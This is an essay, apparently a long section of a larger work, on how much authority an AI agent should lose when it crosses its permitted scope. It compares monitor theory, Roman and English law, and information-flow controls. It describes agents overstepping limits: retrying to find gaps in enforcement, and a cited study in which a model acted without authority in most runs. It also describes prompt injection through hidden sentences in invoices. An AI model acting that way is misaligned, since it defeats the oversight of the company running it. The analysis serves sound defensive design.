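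Software can nearly eliminate the delay between the event and the finding. Before anything opens, an enforcement point compares the folder the agent requested with the folder it may use. The comparison establishes whether the request is outside the agent's permission, and a rule written in advance sets the consequence. This works because a folder's location, unlike Curry's domicile, does not depend on anyone's intentions.

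### Monitors that halt and monitors that suppress

To study the difference between blocking one of a program's actions and terminating the program, computer scientists have asked what a monitor can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor that runs alongside a program and receives each step before the program takes it. The monitor keeps track of its current state and has a table of the steps that each state allows. If the table allows the step, the program takes it and the monitor updates its state. Otherwise the monitor terminates the program. Schneider calls the states and the table together a *security automaton*.

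His simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, which allows both sending and reading. Reading a file moves it to a "file read" state, which does not allow sending and from which it cannot return. The program therefore forfeits its permission to send by doing something it was allowed to do. If it tries to send anyway, the monitor terminates it, and it loses its other permissions too.

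For the invoice agent, the halting rule would be:

> If the next action is outside the scope, block it and stop the program.

The agent reads invoices and makes payments until 15:20, when it requests the payroll folder. The monitor stops the agent before the folder opens. The remaining invoices go unread, and the agent cannot even leave a note about the odd ledger entry.

Schneider concedes that termination "might seem draconian" and considers telling the program about its mistake so that it can try another step. His reason for keeping termination is technical and does not involve deterrence. Suppose a policy says that a program must not wait more than ten steps for some resource. If the program has already waited ten steps and the monitor can offer no alternative to waiting, stopping the program is the only safe response. Letting a monitor choose between stopping and notifying would not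 enlarge the set of policies it could enforce, so he defines monitors by termination, which always works.

Stopping always works because these monitors enforce *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If a run of the program breaks such a rule, it does so at a definite step and nothing later can repair it, so stopping the program before that step prevents the violation. But a monitor that can only stop a program cannot guarantee that anything good happens. In one of Schneider's examples, it can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may still never deliver. Likewise, a monitor can keep the invoice agent from paying the wrong people but cannot ensure that it pays the right ones.

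This kind of monitor works only if it can stop the program and the program cannot alter the monitor. It must also detect every way of performing the forbidden act. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, start from the same kind of monitor but treat it as an editor of the program's stream of actions. Their *truncation automaton* can only halt the program. A *suppression automaton* can also delete one action and let the program carry on, and an *edit automaton* can insert actions of its own as well. Refusal is the simplest use of suppression:

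> If the next action is outside the scope, drop it and let the program continue.

Under this rule the payroll folder stays closed, and at 15:21 the agent opens the next invoice.

A suppression automaton can produce forfeiture too. Ligatti and colleagues note that halting a program is equivalent to suppressing all its later actions. The monitor needs only one extra piece of memory, which can be written as a variable *q* that starts at "live":

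> If *q* is live and the action is in scope, allow it.
>
> If *q* is live and the action is out of scope, drop it and set *q* to lost.
>
> If *q* is lost, drop every action.

Refusal would leave *q* unchanged, whereas forfeiture changes it once and no rule changes it back. Any return of authority therefore has to come from outside the monitor.

One of their theorems shows that if a program might attempt any sequence of actions, halting monitors and suppressing monitors can "precisely enforce" the same policies, namely the safety properties. A monitor precisely enforces a policy if it never lets a forbidden run through and never interferes with a run that obeys the policy. It need not preserve any of the remaining work once a program has attempted something forbidden.

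Refusal therefore protects the payroll records from the 15:20 attempt just as well as forfeiture does. The argument for taking away the agent's other permissions must rest on what the attempt suggests about its later actions, or on how the rule affects agents that have not yet crossed the boundary. How much an agent should lose for one crossing is a separate question.

The two monitors do differ when the program can follow only certain sequences. Ligatti and colleagues imagine programs that acquire a resource, use it up to twice and then release it. If the operator allows only one use, a suppression automaton deletes the second use and lets the release go ahead, while a truncation automaton has to stop the program at the second use, so the release never happens. Similarly, if an invoice agent locked the ledger and was then halted for trying the payroll folder, the ledger would stay locked.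 A monitor that can insert actions could release the lock before halting the agent.

### Checking while access continues

The monitors above respond to actions, but access can also last for hours after a single request. Traditional access control makes its decision when the request arrives and does not look again. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, add checks during use. The letters ABC refer to the three things that the system can check: authorizations, obligations that somebody has to fulfil, and conditions. In its simplest form, the rule is:

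> While access continues, keep testing its condition. If the condition fails, end the access.

Suppose the invoice agent opens a session with the ledger at 15:00. If the system checks the session's condition only at the start, the session could still be open at 19:00. If it checks continuously, it closes the session at 18:00 because the time limit has passed, which is expiry. The payroll attempt would not affect the ledger session, because the session's condition does not refer to payroll.

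In a set of slides on the model, Sandhu describes the missing element, *mutability*, which means that a user's or program's recorded attributes can change as a side effect of what it does. The company could record an attribute called "has left scope" for the agent, initially false, and require it to be false in every session. The payroll attempt would set it to true, and at the next check the agent would lose the invoice folder, the ledger and the payment service together.

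This is forfeiture if nothing ever resets the attribute, and automatic suspension if the attribute returns to false after ten minutes. An attribute could also hold the running total used to enforce the agent's spending limit. Usage control can therefore express most of the rows in the table, and the company chooses among them by deciding which events change an attribute and whether the change is permanent.

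The loss takes effect only when the system next checks. If the system checks each session once a minute, the agent could keep writing to the ledger for almost a minute after forfeiting the right. Short-lived credentials have a similar gap, which lasts until the next renewal.

### Seccomp: an error or a killed process

Linux already offers both responses. A program uses *system calls* to have the operating system's kernel do things such as open files or network connections. A facility called seccomp lets a program, or the software that launches it, install a filter that the kernel applies to each call. A process cannot remove the filter, and any process it starts inherits it.

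When seccomp appeared in 2005, it allowed a process to do little more than read and write files already open, and the kernel killed the process if it tried anything else. Filters added in 2012 offered a choice of responses. With the setting `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO`, the kernel blocks a forbidden call and returns an error to the program. With `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS`, added later, it blocks the call and kills the whole process.

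Suppose the invoice agent writes a short script to match invoices against the ledger, and the company runs the script under a filter that forbids network connections. The script tries to connect to an outside server, and the filter blocks the attempt under either setting. Under the error setting, the script receives an error and can go on matching invoices or try to connect again. Under the kill setting, the kernel ends the script with the matching half done and closes the invoice files it was permitted to read.

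The folder rule is harder to enforce this way. A seccomp filter can examine a system call's number and the raw values passed with it. But a program passes a file name as an address in memory, and the filter cannot look up what is stored there. It can forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot distinguish the invoice folder from the payroll folder, so some other component has to check the path.

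Killing a process can also leave some of its authority in place. Child processes that the script started keep running, and the company's application may launch the script again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that a process's exit shows only that the process has stopped. Its authority may survive in a credential that another program holds, or in a job that a remote service has already accepted. If the invoice agent had passed its payment token to a second agent before the kernel killed it, the second agent could still pay suppliers.

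## How much authority one crossing should cost

Roman jurists disagreed about how much a man should lose for exceeding his instructions. *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook Gaius wrote in the second century AD, gives the example of someone who agrees to buy an estate for another person for 100,000 sesterces and then pays 150,000. Under this arrangement, called a mandate, the buyer worked for nothing but could sue his principal to recover what he had spent. Gaius reports that the jurists Sabinus and Cassius thought this buyer could recover nothing, even if he offered to hand over the estate for the agreed 100,000. If he had paid less than 100,000, he could have recovered what he spent, because an instruction to buy at one price includes buying for less if possible.

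The followers of another jurist, Proculus, let the buyer recover 100,000 if he handed over the estate, and left him to bear the other 50,000. Kacprzak (2017), in *Excess of Mandate and the Alleged Strictness of the Sabinians*, notes that most modern scholars find this obviously fairer and look for reasons why Sabinus's school was so harsh. An excerpt from another of Gaius's works, preserved in the Digest, a sixth-century collection, also favors Proculus's view and calls it the kinder one.

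The Sabinians had a good argument, though, which the jurist Paulus records in the Digest. It would be unfair if the buyer could hold the principal to the deal when the principal could not hold the buyer to it. Kacprzak explains how this could happen. If nobody would sell the estate for 100,000, the buyer no longer had to buy it for the principal and could buy it for himself. Suppose he pays 150,000. If the estate turns out to be worth 200,000, he can keep it. If it has a hidden defect and is worth only 60,000, he can invoke the mandate and pass it to the principal for 100,000. The milder rule thus lets him gamble while the principal covers part of his losses.

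The buyer also had a safe alternative. In another passage Kacprzak discusses, Gaius writes that a man who finds he cannot carry out a mandate must tell the principal as soon as he can, so that the principal can make other arrangements. On Kacprzak's reading, a buyer who did this because the price was too high owed the principal nothing.

Even Sabinus and Cassius took away only the buyer's claim from this one purchase. Nothing in the passage cancels other commissions the buyer held from the same principal. Suppose the invoice agent has 1,900 euros of its limit left and tries to pay a supplier 2,000. A payment service following the Sabinian rule would reject the whole payment, and one following the Proculian rule would send 1,900. Under either rule the agent could still read invoices, which forfeiture would prevent.

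### Undoing a permission from the start

An English rule went further than either Roman school because it applied retroactively. In *The Six Carpenters' Case* (1610), the court resolved that anyone who enters a place by authority of law and then abuses that authority is a trespasser *ab initio*, "from the beginning". The abuse makes even the entry wrongful, although it was lawful at the time.

The carpenters themselves were not held liable for trespass. According to LawTeacher's *The Six Carpenters Case* (2018), they had paid for wine and bread at a tavern, then ordered more and refused to pay for it, and John Vaux sued them for trespass. But the court also resolved that an omission cannot make somebody a trespasser from the beginning, and not paying was an omission.

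The rule did not cover permission from a private party. According to the textbook chapter *Intentional Invasion of Land* (Thomson Reuters), a theatre-goer who misbehaves becomes a trespasser only if he ignores a request to leave. This may be because a theatre can choose whom to admit and on what terms, whereas a householder has no say over an officer with legal authority to enter. The invoice agent is closer to the theatre-goer because its authority comes from the company that runs it.

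Courts later retreated from the rule even for officers. In *Elias v Pasmore* (1934), two policemen lawfully entered premises to arrest a man and seized some items they had no right to take. They had trespassed only with regard to the documents they took unlawfully, according to CSJMU's *Trespass to Property* (2022), a set of university lecture notes. In a 1968 case, Lord Denning called the rule "a by-product of the old forms of action" and proposed discarding it along with them. LawTeacher links the doubts in that case to the rule's effect on constables carrying out search warrants. The Thomson Reuters chapter says the rule can be justified, at best, as a safeguard against abuse of government power.

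Cancelling an agent's authority retroactively, from the start, would cause similar trouble. By 15:20 the invoice agent has paid 3,100 euros to suppliers who did nothing wrong, and its attempt to open the payroll folder is weak evidence that those payments were improper. Total loss of authority is much easier to justify if it begins at the crossing.

### The argument for losing everything

The argument has four premises:

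1. An agent that tries to leave its scope is more likely than other agents to be mistaken or under somebody else's control.
2. Such an agent could do damage with the permissions it still has.
3. If the system only refuses the request, the agent can try again, and a later attempt may succeed.
4. The damage that total loss prevents outweighs the work it interrupts.

If all four are true, the company should end the agent's authority the first time it tries to leave its scope.

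How much a crossing reveals depends heavily on how often sound agents cross. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised, meaning that it is following an outsider's instructions, and that compromised agents try to leave their scope in half of their runs. Let *p* be the share of agents that are compromised, *c* the chance that a compromised agent crosses during a run, and *s* the chance that a sound one does. Then Bayes' rule gives the share of crossings that come from compromised agents:

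> *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

The table applies this to 100,000 agents, each running once. The last row gives the break-even point, which is how much harm a compromised agent would have to do, relative to the harm of stopping an agent, for total loss of authority to be worthwhile on average.

| | Sound agents cross 1 time in 100 | Sound agents cross 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agents that cross | 50 | 50 |
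| Sound agents that cross | 999 | about 10 |
| Share of crossings that mean compromise | about 5% | about 83% |
| Break-even damage | about 21 times the cost of stopping | about 1.2 times the cost of stopping |

The compromised agents behave identically in both columns. Only the number of innocent crossings changes, and having fewer of them makes a crossing strong evidence of compromise instead of weak evidence.

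A company can influence that number. A sound agent told only to reconcile November's invoices may well open the payroll folder to explain an odd ledger entry. The same attempt is much more suspicious if the company has told the agent that payroll is off limits and given it a way to ask about odd entries. Vague boundaries make innocent crossings more common, and so do monitors that flag permitted requests as forbidden.

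A second crossing is further evidence that an agent is compromised. Even if sound agents cross 1 time in 100, about 71% of agents that cross in two separate runs would be compromised, provided the crossings are independent. They often won't be, because a sound agent that has misunderstood its limits will probably make the same mistake again.

#### Are the remaining permissions unsafe?

An agent that misjudges its limits can still be reliable at its task. If the invoice agent opened the payroll folder on a bookkeeper's hunch, it may still match invoices well. But if it opened the folder because of a sentence hidden in an invoice, anything it does afterwards could serve the person who wrote that sentence.

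The damage also depends on what the agent can still do. At 15:20 the invoice agent can pay out at most 1,900 euros more, all of it to approved suppliers, though it could also fill the ledger with false entries. Suppose stopping the agent costs 200 euros of staff time. If sound agents cross 1 time in 100, total loss of authority breaks even when a compromised agent would otherwise do about 4,200 euros of damage. If they cross 1 time in 10,000, the break-even point falls to about 240 euros. This assumes that stopping the agent prevents all the damage, which it would not do if the agent had already passed a credential to another program.

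A narrow scope therefore weakens the case for forfeiture, because there is less to protect. The case for an agent losing all its authority would be much stronger if it had a key to the whole finance drive and no spending limit, although it would be better still for the company to give it a key to fewer files.

#### Repeated attempts

When the enforcement point catches an attempt, refusing it works as well as stopping the agent, as Ligatti and colleagues' theorem implies. Stopping the agent helps because the enforcement point may miss other attempts, such as those made through a second tool that reaches the folder without passing through it.

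If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Software can make 50 attempts quickly, and if there is no penalty for failure, nothing discourages it from continuing. The Sabinians objected to a similar free option for the buyer, who could gamble on the higher price and fall back on the mandate if he lost.

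The 64% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If the check works, fifty identical requests will all fail. But an agent that learns from each error message and tries a different route could do better than independent guesses.

Most of the protection comes from limiting the number of attempts, and the limit can be higher than one. Ending the agent's authority after one attempt keeps the chance of success at 2%, and ending it after three keeps it at about 6%. The count also has to carry over after a restart. If the company's application replaces each agent that loses its authority with a new one that has full permissions, fifty agents making one attempt each have the same combined 64% chance of success as one agent making fifty.

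### Objections to total loss

#### It penalises honest exploration

An agent often cannot know in advance which resources a task will need. Zhou and Zhang point out that it may have to inspect some resources before it can tell which permissions each possible plan requires. If one crossing removes all of an agent's authority, looking in the wrong place ends the job, so the rule most hinders agents whose work is unfamiliar or badly specified.

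One reply is to authorise some of the exploring, which Zhou and Zhang suggest doing in stages. The company first permits a limited search, and the agent uses what it finds to look for a plan within its existing permissions. Any request for more permissions goes to a person separately. The invoice agent might be allowed to list folder names across the finance drive but open only the invoices. It could then ask the manager about the payroll folder instead of trying to open it.

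Asking serves the same purpose here as telling the principal did under a Roman mandate. A strict rule is easier to defend if the holder can stop and report a problem without losing anything, so the company must not treat the question itself as a crossing. But asking helps only if the agent detects it is near a boundary, so it does not help with the violations described earlier in which the model lacks the facts that make an action forbidden.

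#### An outsider can make an agent cross

Total loss of authority also gives outsiders a way to stop a company's agents. An attacker could disrupt the November reconciliation by sending an invoice with a hidden sentence telling the agent to look in the payroll folder. If the agent obeys, it loses all its authority, and the attacker has halted the company's payments without stealing a credential. The same invoice could also stop the replacement agent.

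A defender of total loss can answer that an agent that obeys a stranger's sentence about payroll might also obey one about payments, so stopping it is right even if the attacker wanted it stopped. This argument is persuasive for an agent with broad permissions, but interrupting the invoice agent, which can pay only approved suppliers, could easily do more harm than it prevents.

The objection also undermines the calculation above, which assumed a fixed background rate of 1 compromised agent in 1,000. An attacker can raise that rate for an afternoon by putting the same sentence in thousands of invoices. Crossings that afternoon are stronger evidence of compromise, but they point more to a problem with the invoices than with the agents. The useful response is to find and remove those invoices before launching another agent.

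To decide how much authority an agent should lose for a crossing, the system has to record where each request came from. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to send a summary to one partner contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but a retrieved document asks the agent to copy in Bob as well. The agent needs the directory to choose the permitted recipient, while the document proposes a disclosure that nobody authorised. If the records preserve this difference and the agent tries to email Bob, the company can quarantine the document and end the agent's authority only if it later crosses the line without such a prompt.

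#### Lost work has a cost

If the agent loses all its authority at 15:20, somebody must work out what it had finished, and that may take longer than letting the agent complete the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, makes the related point that a decision to replace an agent in the middle of a task has to take into account the overhead and the wasted resources.

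Better records reduce this disruption but do not remove it. If the agent saves its progress after every invoice, a person or another agent can resume from there. Whoever resumes still has to decide how far to trust the saved work, because a compromised agent could have written false results before it crossed any boundary.

### Losing part of the authority

A proconsul lost all of his imperium at once when he crossed the pomerium, but software can remove an AI agent's permissions one at a time. A company therefore has options between refusing one request and revoking all of them.

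After the payroll attempt, the company's system could make the invoice agent read-only. The agent could still open invoices and compare them with the ledger, but not change the ledger or send money. If nothing restores those rights automatically, the agent has forfeited its authority to write and pay but kept its authority to read. It could list proposed payments for the manager to release herself, so most of the work would still get done.

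Tomašev and colleagues argue that actions with irreversible effects, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. On that basis, the invoice agent should lose its right to make payments before its right to write ledger entries, because a ledger entry is easier to correct, provided the ledger keeps its history.

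Read-only status protects money and records better than it protects secrets. An agent that can read confidential files and search the web could put what it has read into a search query, which would send the information outside the company without changing any files. To prevent this, the company would have to cut off the agent's access to either the files or the search tool.

Another option is to suspend the agent until a person has reviewed what happened. This preserves the work in progress and lets the reviewer check things that the enforcement point cannot, such as whether the ledger entry really looked like a salary advance. The agent loses its authority automatically at first, but a person decides whether the loss becomes permanent, so a permanent loss is a revocation.

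Suspension works badly if sound agents cross often. With the invented figures for a rate of 1 in 100, a reviewer would see about 20 sound agents for each compromised one, and might start approving them without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this problem as one of span of control, the number of workers that one manager can effectively supervise. For AI agents, this is the number a human expert can watch without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Delay is also a problem. If nobody reviews the invoice agent before its permissions expire at 18:00, suspending them has the same effect as revoking them all.

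The response can also vary with the boundary. If the agent tries to pay 2,000 euros with 1,900 left, it may have made an arithmetic error, and rejecting the payment is probably enough. The payroll attempt is harder to interpret and might justify read-only status or a review. If the agent tries to alter the enforcement point or copy its own credential to an outside server, immediate loss of all authority is much easier to defend, because an agent reconciling invoices has almost no innocent reason to do either. The harshest response belongs at boundaries that sound agents almost never cross, because a crossing there is strong evidence that something is wrong and the rule interrupts little honest work.

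### Changing the delegation or finding another route

In the DeepMind proposal, Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy should not be fixed, and that the delegator may limit that autonomy according to how far it trusts the agent. The delegator should monitor the work and be able to switch to another agent partway through. The proposal calls for immediate termination if a security system identifies an action as potentially malicious or harmful.

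Other problems get a more measured response. When an agent exceeds its budget, fails a check on its intermediate work or stops answering, the delegating party has a reason to change the arrangement. That party looks for the cause, considers possible responses and decides how quickly to act, with responses prepared in advance for urgent cases. The system is graded, but much of it is not forfeiture, because somebody or something still has to decide what to do. Slow work or a rise in the price of computing can also trigger a change, even though the agent has crossed no boundary.

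The proposal comes closer to forfeiture when it recommends contracts that penalize breaches automatically. If the agreed penalty were the loss of the agent's permissions, a breach would end them without anyone having to decide again. The contracts would also protect the agent's side by providing compensation if the task is cancelled and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. The Sabinians gave the buyer no such protection, although a rise in the price of the estate might well have been unforeseen.

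A trust score can reflect more evidence than a single boundary can. It could fall a little after one odd request and a lot after several. But a score threshold is harder to predict than a folder boundary, and a trustworthy agent could lose its permissions after a series of small failures, none of which broke a rule. An agent could also build up a good score and then use it for one harmful act. A company could avoid some of these problems by using the score to set the agent's scope before a task and keeping fixed rules for crossings during the task.

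Other researchers are looking for ways to let an agent continue safely after a block. Zhou and Zhang group two such systems, Prudentia and APPA, under the name "controlled continuation". Prudentia gives the agent the policies and the handling restrictions on its data while it is planning, so that it can avoid blocked routes and unnecessary requests for approval. It also separates permission to trust a piece of data from approval to perform an action. APPA checks each proposed tool call before it runs, and uses isolated branches of work and policy-controlled recovery steps to help the agent continue.

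Zhou and Zhang propose that, among the plans that would do the job well enough, the system should look for one that requires only permissions the agent already has. A plan to explain the odd ledger entry by reading payroll fails this test, but a plan to mark the entry as unmatched and finish the other invoices passes if the manager will accept one unexplained entry. If no plan passes, the system can ask for a specific extra permission, propose a smaller result or seek clarification.

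This approach suits the agent with the bookkeeper's hunch, because that agent needs a permitted way to finish the job. It is riskier with a compromised agent, because helping an agent around each block also gives it more chances to find a gap. The company could combine the two approaches by letting the agent replan after its first blocked request, withdrawing its right to pay at the same time, and ending its remaining authority if it tries the payroll folder again by another route.

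## What can serve as a boundary for a software agent

A boundary should be exact enough for software to check. The agent should also be able to find out where the boundary is, because otherwise it will cross it by accident and lose permissions that it was using well.

| Boundary | Is it exact? | Can the agent know where it lies? | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of resources | Yes, if each name leads to one resource | Yes | Yes |
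| Arguments of an action | Yes, for listed values | Yes, until the tool changes | Yes, but not what the tool does with them |
| Spending total | Yes | Only if it can find out what others have spent | Yes, with a shared running total |
| Time | Yes, given one clock | Yes | Yes |
| Network or region | Only after somebody defines "inside" | Often not | Yes, if a trusted component reports the location |
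| Purpose | No | Partly | Only through a substitute, such as a fixed list of tasks |
| Identity after an update | Depends on which changes count | Often not | Partly |

The invoice agent's limits all come from the first four rows.

### Resources, arguments and time

A list of resources is the easiest boundary to work with. *Overlaying Governance* argues that nobody can list everything an agent might do, so it is more practical to restrict what the agent can reach. Names can still be misleading, since a shortcut in the invoice folder could point to a payroll file. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that works out which object a request would reach, then confirms at the moment of use that the request reaches it.

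An action's arguments are the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool. *SchemaCaps* (2026), which examines how tools change after users approve them, counts an argument as carrying authority if its value determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. The payee of a payment carries authority by that test, but the number of results to show per page does not.

This boundary can move while the agent does nothing. In one real update, a tool that runs commands began to let the agent choose the interpreter, the program that carries out the command. An existing rule about permitted commands was written for one interpreter, so it no longer determined what could run. *SchemaCaps* proposes that a permission should survive an update only if the new version accepts no new value for any argument that carries authority. Software can test this by comparing the tool's old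 and new published descriptions. If the arguments are unlabelled, it can treat them all as carrying authority. The comparison cannot detect a change in the server's behaviour if the description stays the same.

A deadline is exact as long as every component uses the same clock. A count of actions can also serve as the boundary. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives each grant a budget of protected actions, so a permission might end after fifty payments, regardless of the time.

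### Conditional delegation as territory

Among current designs, the conditional delegation in *Overlaying Governance* is the closest to a Roman province. It is valid only while a stated condition holds, such as "region = EU".

The framework arranges resources in nested areas. For example, a document might belong to a folder, the folder to a project, and the project to a department. An agent is active in an area while the system keeps a session record for it there. To read a document, the agent needs an active session in the document's area or in a larger area that contains it. It also needs an unbroken chain of delegations from a person who is allowed to read the document.

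Suppose Bob, an engineer, lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the system opens a session for it in the engineering area. The agent can now read the engineering folders that Bob can read. If the hour runs out, or somebody removes the session, one of the two requirements fails and the agent loses access to them all at the next check. Nobody has to find and cancel the permissions one by one. *Overlaying Governance* proves that access ends whenever either requirement fails. Checking at every request is also fast. In the largest simulation, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds.

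Unlike a governor's position on one side of a river, an agent's location is an entry in a database. "Region = EU" might refer to the server that runs the model, the place that stores the data or the customer's home, and these can differ for a single request. Somebody has to choose which one counts, and a trusted component has to report it. The agent may have no way of finding out which country its own server is in.

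A regional condition only suspends authority, like the corporate-network condition on the email agent. To make a region work as the pomerium did, the system would have to record the agent's departure permanently, for example with the "has left scope" attribute described earlier.

An agent cannot respect a condition if it cannot detect that the condition has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gave agents written instructions to make a change only while their approval and its conditions still held, then altered the authority partway through. A GPT model completed the action without authority in 25 of 36 such runs. When it had a tool to look up the current status, it used the tool after the authority changed in 34 of the 36 runs and went ahead without authority in only 2.

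### Purpose and identity

"Use this data only to reconcile invoices" states what the finance manager cares about, but no program can check it directly. Zhang and Zhang point out that software can mechanically test whether a grant is still live, whether the requested effects are within its limits and whether any budget remains. Deciding whether an action serves the goal may require a judgement about meaning, and a cautious judge will reject some legitimate actions. They avoid this problem in their formal model by assuming that goals come from a fixed list of tasks, not from free text. A program can then check purpose because somebody has replaced it with something more definite, much as Rome's *provincia* went from meaning a task to meaning a territory.

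The phase of a job can sometimes serve as a boundary in place of its purpose. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it keeps the same model, tools and memory, but its next action affects other people. Publishing is an identifiable operation, so a system can require a separate permission for it without determining what the agent is trying to achieve.

An agent can also stop being the one the manager approved. Its supplier may replace the model, or the agent may save new instructions to its memory or acquire another tool. Under Zhang and Zhang's design, each grant sets a ceiling on the agent's effects and includes a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. If the monitor detects any other change, it suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Good performance can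 earn the agent more authority beneath the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

How exact this boundary is depends on which changes count. A company could compute a fingerprint of the agent's entire state and void the grant if a single byte differs. That is exact, but an agent that keeps notes in its memory would lose its permissions after the first invoice. If the company fingerprints only the list of tools, the agent can take notes without losing its permissions, but it also keeps them when the supplier swaps in a different model. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often either error would occur.

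Shajari is less strict about updates. After a relevant change, the system works out the agent's authority again from policy and current evidence, and the old authority can continue if the evidence explicitly covers the changed agent. This is a new decision, so it is not forfeiture. A suspension after a supplier's update is not forfeiture either, because the agent did nothing to cause it. If the agent changes itself, such as by installing a tool, that could count as the agent crossing the boundary.

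### A limit lost between the policy and the credential

Even an exact boundary can be lost before it reaches the service that should enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to one contact at a partner organisation. The written policy correctly records the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver any message to anyone.

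Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system breaks:

> α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *ℰ(M(P))* is the set of effects those controls would let the agent cause. The function α translates each effect into the policy's terms, so a particular network request becomes "send *S* to Bob". *⟦P⟧* is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect that the controls allow.

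In the email case, the right side contains only one effect, sending *S* to Alice. The left side also contains sending *S* to Bob, sending Bob the payroll file, and many other effects. The condition therefore fails as soon as the system issues the credential, even if the agent never writes to Bob. Overly strict controls do not violate the condition, so a service that blocked some messages to Alice would satisfy it, although it would hinder useful work.

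A mail service that has only the general permission cannot detect when an agent crosses the boundary, so it cannot trigger forfeiture. The company has to either make the service check the recipient and content or check them itself before the request reaches the service.

Software can verify the condition only if the policy is in a suitably restricted formal language, the translation α includes every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the checks. Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool should come with an *effect contract*, which lists what the tool can read, send and change, and who can receive the data. If the contract omits an effect, the check may wrongly pass. A tool that starts forwarding data to an outside company would need a new contract even if its name and arguments stayed the same. *SchemaCaps*'s comparison of published descriptions would miss that kind of change.

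### Two agents and one limit

A task's limit can be exceeded even when every agent obeys its own limit. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent hands the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one item. Both do so, and the user ends up with two.

The invoice agent had 1,900 euros left at 15:20. If it has two sub-agents and both check the balance at the same moment, each will see enough for a payment of 1,500 euros, and together they can spend 3,000. The company could prevent this by giving each sub-agent 950 euros in advance, but then neither could make the payment. A better solution is a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves money before it pays. Checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step, so that only 400 euros are available to the second sub-agent.

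Retries can break a limit in the same way. If a payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, which lets the service recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan, perhaps by splitting the payment or switching to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match. Until someone finds out whether the first request went through, the shared record has to treat the money as possibly spent.

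*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a history and a budget for each session, so it can reject a combination of actions that it would allow separately. Zhou and Zhang note that its guarantee assumes the system decides on requests one at a time. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, still list limits on combined actions among the main unresolved gaps.

A shared spending total is also a poor trigger for forfeiting authority, because the second sub-agent exceeds the limit only if the first has just reserved money, which the second could not have known.

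### Boundaries that an agent crosses by reading

Schneider's example of a program that loses the right to send messages once it has read a file has older counterparts. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, set out several rules for protecting the integrity of data, meaning its freedom from corruption by less reliable sources. His *low-water-mark* rule gives every program and every file a level. A program may read anything, but each time it does:

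> The program's new level is the lower of its old level and the file's level.

The program can write only to files at or below its own level. If a trusted program reads one untrusted web page, it becomes untrusted and can no longer change a trusted file. Reading trusted files afterwards does not restore its level.

This is forfeiture, although the program did nothing wrong. A program can therefore update the ledger and then read the web, but not the other way round. The invoice agent would lose its authority to pay anybody when it opened the first invoice, because invoices come from outside the company.

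David Brewer and Michael Nash published the *Chinese Wall* rule in 1989 for financial firms whose consultants advise competing clients. The firm groups its clients by industry. A consultant may open any client's file first, but once she has opened one bank's file, she may not open another bank's. She may still open an oil company's file. Her own choices therefore create the boundary, but a program can check it exactly using a record of the files she has opened.

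The rule also restricts writing, because two consultants could otherwise get around the wall together. Suppose one has read bank A's file, the other has read bank B's, and both work for the same oil company. The first could copy bank A's figures into the oil company's file, where the second could read them. Two sub-agents that share a folder could pass information the same way.

### FIDES: labels on everything an agent reads

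*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies related ideas to AI agents in a system called FIDES. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. If the agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them were, and only people who could read all of them may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

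The reader labels resemble the Chinese Wall, but they restrict who can receive information. An agent that has read a confidential file from one bank can still open a competing bank's file, which the Chinese Wall would prevent. However, there may be no client who is allowed to read both files, in which case the agent can't send the combined result to any client.

FIDES applies two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers. Depending on the case, a policy can require either condition or both.

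The simplest agent of this type has one label for its whole conversation, which works like Biba's rule. After it reads one untrusted email, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and it can't make any more payments in that conversation.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces the number of tasks agents complete on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. To test security, they paired each task with all the planted attacks for its setting. They treated a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so a single attack in the body of an email made the body of every email untrusted. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

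| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
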